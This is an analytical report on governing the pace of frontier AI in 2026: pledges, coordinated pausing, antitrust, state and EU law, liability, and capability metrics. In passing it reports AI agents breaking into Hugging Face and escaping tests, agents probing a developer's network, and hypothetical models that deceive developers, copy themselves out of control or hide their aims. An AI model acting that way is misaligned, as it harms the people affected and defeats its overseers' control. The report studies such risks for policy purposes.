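At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Twelve of the 20 eventually published one. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even the highest-scoring company could have reached 52% by adopting the best practices from the other frameworks.

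Both studies describe the situation in 2025, and companies have since published new frameworks and let in outside evaluators. Nobody can judge compliance with the 2026 accord until its first deadline passes. The older record suggests that companies keep promises more reliably when doing so requires little sacrifice and the result is visible, as with publishing a document. Slowing down requires a large sacrifice and is hard to see without evaluators.

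### A pledge that waits for the others

The main reason companies give for not slowing down alone is that their rivals would overtake them. A conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect only if a stated event occurs or enough other parties make the same promise. It removes that reason, at least when companies sign it.

Take four leading developers and the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If all four slow down, each gets 4. If all race, each gets 2. If one races while three slow down, the racer gets 5 and the others get 0. Suppose that three have signed a pledge to slow down and the fourth is deciding:

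| Type of pledge | The fourth signs | The fourth refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Binds each company as soon as it signs | All get 4 | The fourth gets 5, the others 0 |
| Binds only when all four have signed | All get 4 | All get 2 |

The fourth company gains by refusing the ordinary pledge. The other three can foresee this, so they have no reason to sign. Refusing the conditional pledge leaves the fourth company with 2 instead of 4. Signing is also safe for the other three, because if anyone refuses, they keep racing and are no worse off than before.

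The pledge does not remove the temptation to cheat once it is in force. A company that secretly races gets 5 as long as nobody notices. If the others find out and start racing too, it gets 2. When q is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth:

(1 − q) × 5 + q × 2 = 5 − 3q

If q is more than one third, this is less than the 4 it gets by keeping the pledge. In this example, evaluators who catch more than one in three cases of cheating are enough, without a fine. If a developer could gain a decisive lead by cheating before anyone caught it, the evaluators would have to be much better.

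Requiring every company to sign makes the pledge less likely to take effect. If each of the four companies is 70% likely to sign, and each decides independently, the pledge has only a 24% chance of taking effect. Letting it bind when any three have signed would raise this to 65%, but would leave those three exposed to a competitor that isn't bound. Until the pledge takes effect, the outcome depends on the most reluctant of the four leaders. Afterwards, it depends much less on who leads the companies, provided that a new chief executive cannot withdraw at will. A fifth developer that nobody thought worth including could also undermine the pledge.

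No frontier developer has publicly signed a pledge of this kind. Hassabis and the chief executives who endorsed a slower pace on 12 September have expressed much the same wish, and asking them to sign a written conditional pledge would test whether they meant it.

### Plans filed in advance

Mengesha proposes a more modest arrangement, a public registry of emergency plans. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for a set of hypothetical crises, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Each plan would state what event would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. A rotating panel of experts would choose the scenarios, and the plans would be checked for gaps and conflicts between them.

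The main benefit of commitments is that each organisation would know what to expect from the others. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people wanted to prevent a disaster and understood the stakes, but still failed to cooperate when they did not know at what point the disaster would be triggered. Companies that cannot agree on how likely a catastrophe is may still be able to say what they would do if they saw one coming.

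Such a plan can also take a decision away from whoever is on duty. If OpenAI had filed a plan to stop any test in which agents probed its internal network, the alert of 27 June would have ended the test without anyone having to judge how serious the alert was.

To discourage empty promises, a company could post a bond or buy insurance that it would forfeit if its declared trigger occurred and it did nothing. Somebody would have to decide whether the trigger had occurred, which can be hard, as METR's doubt about Anthropic's early warning threshold suggests. Mengesha also warns that companies might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, and that everyone might feel safer than they should. A first version would need only scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans.

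### Pausing together

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Whenever a model failed a test, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would study the danger, agree on precautions and resume only when the precautions met a set standard.

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may now have to delay the model while its rivals carry on. If its rivals had to pause too, it would lose less ground by reporting the danger honestly, so it would have more reason to look. But rivals would also learn from the report that the ability is within reach and could aim for it, and a company that was about to overtake the leader would resent stopping because of the leader's model.

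Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing, from weakest to strongest. Developers could pause under public pressure alone, sign an agreement to pause, hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any of their models failed its tests, or face a legal duty to test and pause. Parts of the common-auditor version already exist, because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the promise to stop is missing. A common auditor would make the standard more even and breaches easier to see, but its mistakes would affect every developer that relied on it.

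A mutual insurer would give AI developers a financial reason to watch one another. Its customers own it, so they jointly pay for the damage that any of them causes. Suppose four developers share all losses equally, and one of them has a 4% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected loss is $800 million a year, of which each of the other three bears $200 million. Insisting on precautions that cut the chance to 1% would save each of them an expected $150 million a year, and they could expel the careless member if it refused.

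Equal shares would also let the careless company pass three-quarters of its expected loss on to the others. The insurer would therefore need to inspect its members and charge the riskier ones more. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a related rule, under which the rest of the industry pays for any damage the responsible firm cannot afford. Neither arrangement would do much about the worst outcome, human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. They could still reduce that risk indirectly, if the precautions that prevent a $20 billion accident also prevent a larger one.

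### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

Some of these arrangements may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit what competitors sell, and rarely accept justifications for them. If the four leading developers agreed to improve their models more slowly, their customers could complain that the developers were acting as a cartel and withholding better products.

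An agreement among AI developers to slow down could run into American antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay the development of devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled without a trial. The alleged agreement was similar in form to a joint slowdown in AI, though its purpose was hardly safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

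*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) argues that companies can make many kinds of cooperation on safety compatible with competition law if they design them carefully. A court might treat a common safety test as an ordinary technical standard and weigh its benefits against its costs. Each company may slow down on its own, even after seeing a rival do so, as long as they have not agreed to it. Companies may also jointly ask the government for regulation, as the employees did in July. The Frontier Model Forum says its sharing system ensures compliance with competition law. If an evaluator who works for several developers passes one company's plans to another, a court could treat the evaluator as the go-between in a conspiracy.

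The uncertainty matters because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. State governments can also sue, so informal approval from the White House would not be enough protection. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

American law has a partial model for that support. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies and give them a defence against competition claims. The Attorney General must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials used section 708 in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the Covid pandemic. But the act exists mainly to secure production for national defence, so a company that relied on it to produce AI more slowly would be taking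 a risk.

It would be safer for Congress to pass a specific antitrust exemption. To be useful, the exemption would have to protect companies from private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones. To prevent abuse, it could cover only agreements on named activities, such as the largest training runs or the use of AI to automate AI research, and exclude any agreement on prices, wages or customers. A public agency could approve and supervise each agreement, newcomers could have the right to join, and the exemption could expire unless Congress renewed it. It would not protect the companies in Europe, which has its own competition law.

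### What made nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO is the best-known success of self-policing in a dangerous American industry. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, tells its story.

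About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced people on loan from other operators, who know where to look and are hard to fool. INPO grades the plant and keeps the grade from the public, but it presents the results to the chief executives when they meet. An executive whose plant has done badly has to sit among colleagues who know it and who fear that his plant could ruin them all. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

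Plants became more reliable during the 1980s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the federal regulator also became stricter after the accident. Inspections also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining.

The AI industry shares some of the conditions that helped INPO. A disaster at one developer could turn the public and the government against all developers, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that even a limited incident can put pressure on the whole industry. Under the White House Accord, the companies are to meet regularly, and their auditors could produce the kind of findings that INPO presents to chief executives.

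AI also lacks other conditions that helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) succeed. In the 1980s most electricity companies had a monopoly in their own region, so an operator lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and sharing their safety methods can reveal how they build their models. INPO could compare plants by counting shutdowns, equipment failures and doses of radiation, while AI has no agreed measure of how close a model came to causing harm. Every American nuclear plant operator belonged to INPO, but xAI and the Chinese developers do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

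INPO's members also answered to a regulator that could close their plants. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learnt that operators there had been sleeping on duty, and ordered the reactors to shut down. INPO then sent the company that ran the plant a scathing letter, and the company's two most senior executives left over the following months.

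## What can the law take out of a developer's hands?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1987 because Congress had given it that power. No American regulator has an equivalent power designed for AI models. So far, legislators have mostly required developers to disclose what they are doing.

A law can make a developer's decision visible to outsiders, delay it, make it more expensive, or allow someone else to stop it. Only the last of these takes the decision away from the developer. The table sorts the main laws in force or about to take effect.

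| Law | Makes visible | Delays | Puts a price on | Lets an authority block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Safety framework, risk summaries, critical incidents within 15 days | Nothing | Breaches, up to $1 million each | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Nothing | Breaches, up to $1 million, then $3 million each | No |
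| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Risk summaries, and incidents within 72 hours; from 2028 also a safety framework and a yearly outside audit | Nothing | The same as New York | No |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Risk assessments, serious incidents, the European Commission's own tests | Nothing | Breaches, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the European market |

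### What the three states require

The state laws all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models, which no outsider previously had a right to see.

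These laws make voluntary frameworks somewhat harder to ignore, because a state attorney general can now sue a company that breaks its own framework. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fines are also small. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

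The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to a registration than a licence. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

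The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid the auditor to copy them or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass while running a dangerous model. According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier that has summarised the act, only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

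The duty to report incidents is narrow. All three laws count an incident as critical if loss of control or theft of model weights causes death or injury, or if a catastrophe of the kind the laws describe kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The only other critical incidents are those in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived it in this way. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins it disclosed, so those probably fell outside the duty.

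New York's 72-hour deadline also starts running only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has happened. A short deadline would therefore not have helped in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff had not yet connected the warning signs.

The threshold for a frontier model may already be out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so the state laws would not treat those as frontier models. SB 53 requires a California department to recommend better definitions every year from January 2027, but legislators would still have to adopt them.

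### The European power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations if they are just as capable. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

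These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now test a model itself, demand changes, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as The Next Web explained that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A developer with worldwide sales of $100 billion could be fined $3 billion, a thousand times New York's highest fine for a single breach.

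The power to withdraw a model covers only the European market, so a developer could keep selling the model elsewhere or keep using it to build the next one. The act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. In October The Next Web reported, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped. The Commission may soon have to take a position on this. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

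If those lawyers are right, the strongest AI law in force does not reach the stage at which the best-known accident of 2026 happened.

### American proposals to delay and to stop

Congress has passed nothing comparable. On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, the Senate blocked mandatory safety reviews. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. But in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, says he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so for the next two years a federal law will depend heavily on the president's view of AI.

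The five principles are Dario Amodei's, from his November essay, and he wants them to apply to every company at the frontier:

| Principle | What a law would require | Effect on the developer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Makes it visible |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, and a government power to block releases, training and internal use | Lets someone stop it |
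| Embedded evaluators | Admission of these evaluators to every frontier company | Makes it visible |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors | Delays it |
| Pacing | No training or release beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | Delays or stops it |

The second principle is stronger than Amodei's June proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which followed the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and called for a power to block or reverse a model's release. That power would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, but a power over training and internal use would have.

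The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but has adopted only 14 days at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure. During that time, Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

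A little arithmetic shows what such a wait would do. Suppose a new model lets a company do research s times as fast as the old one. If the company has to carry on with the old model for w days, it falls behind by:

w × (1 − 1/s) days

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets the company back 7 days and a 90-day wait sets it back 45. If the new model adds only 10%, the 14-day wait sets it back little more than a day. If the model makes research 20 times as fast, the company loses almost the full 14 days. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI contributes little to research, and the most delay when AI greatly speeds research up, which is the situation people fear most.

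It also limits how often the cycle can repeat. If every model must wait before it works on the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year and a 90-day wait at most four. Anthropic's version would prevent an explosion that takes days, but 26 rounds of improvement in a year could still be far too many for anyone to check. Somebody would also have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities, and work that makes a model more reliable often makes it both safer and more capable.

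Parekh reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. These steps include postponing the training of its next model from November to January. Amodei's successor could drop all of them, whereas a law would bind both Anthropic and its rivals, no matter who ran the company.

Amodei's essay is also tougher than a confidential draft bill that his company, Anthropic, had been circulating in Congress a few weeks earlier. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have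 overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough".

In November Amodei asked for licensed testers and said a federal law should mainly set a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees about the floor but thinks even the best practices Anthropic cites as an example are "woefully inadequate". Amodei's essay is an outline, so the text of Anthropic's next bill will be a better basis for judging the proposal.

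The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would leave developers the least choice. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban leaves fewer decisions to anyone's judgement, but its effect then depends heavily on how the law defines those traits. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

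### Licences, lawsuits and insurance

A developer that needs a licence must wait until an official is satisfied, whereas a developer that doesn't need one can go ahead until an official notices a danger and steps in. Requiring a licence is safer when the regulator is slow or short of information, but in those circumstances it also delays more harmless models.

A licence is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses aircraft designs, approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei's idea of licensed private testers carries a similar risk if developers choose and pay the testers, who would then have a reason to be lenient.

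Liability leaves the decision with the developer but makes it pay for the harm it causes. The following figures are invented. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets could spend $1.5 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $1 trillion of damage, so the precaution is worth $10 billion to society. Whether the company takes it depends on the rule:

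| Rule | What the company expects to save by taking the precaution | Does it spend $1.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for all harm, and could afford to | 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion | Yes |
| It pays for all harm, up to its $100 billion | 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion | No |
| It pays up to $100 billion, but only if it was careless | 2% × $100 billion = $2 billion | Yes |
| It pays nothing if it has published safety documents | Nothing | No |
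| It must insure itself for $200 billion, whoever is at fault | 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion in premiums | Yes |

A company cannot lose more than it has, so it ignores the other $900 billion of damage. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". A rule that makes it pay only for carelessness can work better here, because a company that takes the precaution avoids the whole bill instead of half of it. That depends on a court recognising the precaution as part of reasonable care, which is hard to predict for a new technology.

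Amodei favours liability based on reasonable care, and thinks compliance with AI regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, is closer to the fourth rule. It would shield a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for harm it caused through carelessness, but not for harm it caused intentionally or recklessly.

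Under any of these rules, no one could collect damages after human extinction or a catastrophe that destroys the courts. Even a smaller disaster could cost far more than the company is worth. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies extra for lesser accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that they pay for the risk while they still can. Courts would have to estimate how bad each accident might have been, and a company whose first accident was a catastrophe would never pay the extra charge.

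Compulsory insurance can make more money available for damages than the company owns. American nuclear operators, for example, must carry $500 million of private cover for each site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to about $16 billion in total. Insurers probably would not sell an AI developer $200 billion of cover. If they refused, the requirement would amount to a ban. If legislators lowered the sum to what insurers would sell, most of the largest risks would again be uncovered.

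Insurance also changes whose estimate of the risk counts. A chief executive who thinks the chance of an accident is 0.1% when it is 2% will see liability as a small cost, even if the damages would be large. An insurer sets the premium by its own estimate, so an overconfident executive has to pay for the risk as the insurer sees it. The company's precautions then depend less on who runs it. The insurer can also be wrong, particularly about a kind of disaster that has never happened, and it has no reason to care about losses above the sum it has insured.

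### Building the capacity first

Licences and testing regimes need officials who understand the models. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build this expertise now and decide later how much to regulate. They think transformative AI could arrive within about ten years. They expect its benefits to outweigh its risks, but think nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. They point out that competent institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the dangers are clear may be unable to act on them.

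They reject leaving the matter to the market, because competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety. They also reject strict rules now, which could drive development abroad and might cover the wrong things. They would instead give governments the power to gather information, protect whistleblowers, train people to test models before release, set voluntary security standards and write definitions that a regulator can update quickly. They argue that taxpayers would bear most of the cost and developers very little. If the coming change could be as large as the Industrial Revolution, even slightly better odds of a good outcome would justify that cost.

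The out-of-date threshold in the state laws supports them on definitions, and so does the order against Fable 5. Anthropic said it got no detailed reasons for that order. Officials with their own testing staff could have given detailed reasons, or might have found that no order was needed.

The argument is weaker as a case for delaying binding rules. Amodei once supported a similar sequence, with transparency first and regulation once the risks became clearer, and by June he believed they had become clearer. Someone who expects the first transformative systems to be uncontrollable would reject the assumption that benefits probably outweigh risks. If a government has excellent information and broad powers but no agreement about when to use those powers, its response still depends on who is in office at the time.

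### Does the decision only move to an official?

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careful person would allow a dangerous model 10% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. An executive or official is as likely to be careful as careless, and their mistakes are independent. If the executive decides alone, the dangerous model goes ahead half the time on average. If an official must also agree, it goes ahead a quarter of the time.

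The official's approval makes the world safer, but the outcome depends heavily on who the official is. With a careful official, the average risk is 5%, and with a careless one it is 45%. Suppose procedural rules narrow the difference, so that the careful official is wrong 40% of the time and the careless one 60%. Averaged over both officials, the risk is still 25%, but it ranges only from 20% to 30% depending on which one is chosen. Good rules should also make officials more accurate on average, which would lower the average risk.

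The most useful rule is probably a written standard, published before any case comes up and limited to named dangers. In June Amodei proposed four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Officials applying the standard should have to rely on tests by people who do not answer to them, give the developer written reasons, and decide by a deadline. Having several commissioners vote would make any single appointment matter less. In November Amodei asked for a process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which is roughly how Anthropic saw the order against Fable 5.

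Under EU law, the European Commission must normally state its grounds and give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it restricts a model. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. An American law could similarly combine speed and restraint by letting one official halt a model at once, with the order lapsing after two weeks unless a commission confirmed it.

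Too much procedure can make a legal power ineffective. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have had to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent, using evidence held mostly by the company. This requirement would have made the power hard to abuse but also hard to use in time. A model with hidden aims might be very dangerous for months before a catastrophe looked imminent.

These protections also do more for developers than for the people their models might endanger. A developer can sue if an official wrongly blocks its model, and under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 American judges can overturn arbitrary decisions. People endangered by a model that an official wrongly ignores have much less recourse, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. A president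 who dislikes regulation could therefore leave a power to stop models unused, and nobody could easily make him use it.

A licence partly solves this, because the developer cannot proceed if the official does nothing. The official could still approve everything, so a law would also need to provide a way to challenge approvals. It could require the agency to publish the test results and its reasons for each approval, and let a state attorney general contest an approval that violated the agency's own standard.

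## How would a common limit on the pace of AI be measured?

Developers who agree to slow down also have to agree on what counts as too fast. Otherwise each company decides for itself whether its next model breaks the agreement, and the least worried company will usually decide that it doesn't. If developers set a numerical limit in advance, rivals and evaluators can check whether each company complies. Even a nearly arbitrary limit makes the outcome depend less on who runs each company, but it lowers the risk only if models beyond it are more dangerous.

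A good measure would therefore rise with the danger. It would also mean the same thing at every company and be hard to game. Developers would know it early, at least before release and preferably before they put a model to work on their own research. There are five main candidates:

| Measure | What it counts | When a developer first knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | Before training starts |
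| Combined benchmark score | Ability across many tests | After training |
| Pretraining loss | How badly the model predicts text it has not seen | During the first stage of training |
| Task length | How long a task the model can usually complete, in human working time | After training |
| Share of AI research done by AI | How much of the developer's research its models do | Once staff are using the model |

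### Training compute

The American state laws on frontier models use training compute as their measure. This is attractive because a company has to plan a large training run in advance, and an arithmetic operation is much the same everywhere. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute.

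If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after t years a fixed cap permits a model that would originally have taken 6^t times as much compute. For a cap of 10^26 operations, that is 6 × 10^26 after one year and 3.6 × 10^27 after two. To keep capability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10^24 by the end of the second year. The factor after two years is 36 at this rate, but it would be 9 if efficiency improved threefold a year and 100 if it improved tenfold.

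Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the 10^26 line in the state laws, which suggests that the problem is already here. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that many of them fell far below it. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. At sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress.

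A cap on a company's total research compute would be harder to escape than a cap on each training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. With less of it, they would also find better methods more slowly. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on a LessWrong post by Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, prefers caps on compute for this reason. He argues that a company that only holds back its models keeps accumulating better methods, and that a rival who stole them could suddenly end the slowdown.

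### Combined benchmark scores

It seems more natural to limit what models can do than what goes into them. A single test is a poor guide, because models soon score close to 100% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about 50 tests. It gives each model an ability C, and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, which reflects how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is:

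1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1 and a new model scores 73% on a test of difficulty 2, its ability must be 3, since a gap of 1 gives 73%. An older model that scores 27% on the same test has an ability of 1. On a harder test, of difficulty 4, the formula predicts 27% for the new model and 5% for the old one. Epoch can therefore compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. In practice, it estimates all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together by finding the values that best fit the scores. It then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150.

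The index covers the finished model, including what it learnt after the first stage of training. A company that wanted an artificially low score would have to make its product worse or lie about it. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks auditors would catch a lie more easily than a subtle change to training.

But the index isn't precise enough to support an exact limit. In Epoch AI's scores from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 154 (margin of error 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 had 152 (149 to 157). A limit of 153 would have stopped Gemini 3 Pro and allowed GPT-5.2, even though the two may not differ in capability. Scores also depend on the choice of tests. OpenAI's o3 gets 147 from Epoch and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic's version mixes public tests with internal ones, which rivals may be unable to run.

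The best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links this to models trained to reason at length, and warns that the evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their efforts. On LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. An index of the industry's best model may not show which company is accelerating, so a common limit would need a separate record for each company.

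### Pretraining loss

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. If the model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers average this loss over text the model has never seen. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, is the same measure in another form.

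In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the company's models' losses since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use loss for shared safety standards. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The right-hand column below converts each loss into a geometric-mean probability.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
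|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. Developers can use loss to anticipate new capabilities before the later stages of training, but they can't use it to predict whether a model will be able to prove theorems or help build weapons.

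*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speedup is four to ten times, and that the capabilities index has not sped up nearly as much.

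If the faster rate continues from the unreleased November model, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and well over two years to reach 0.68. Developers who want a limit at the top of Pachocki's range may therefore have until about February 2027 to agree on it.

The rate may not continue. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary research then arrived at once. That would produce the same bend in the graph without AI speeding up its own development. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a fault in the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that OpenAI admits it has little unseen text to test on.

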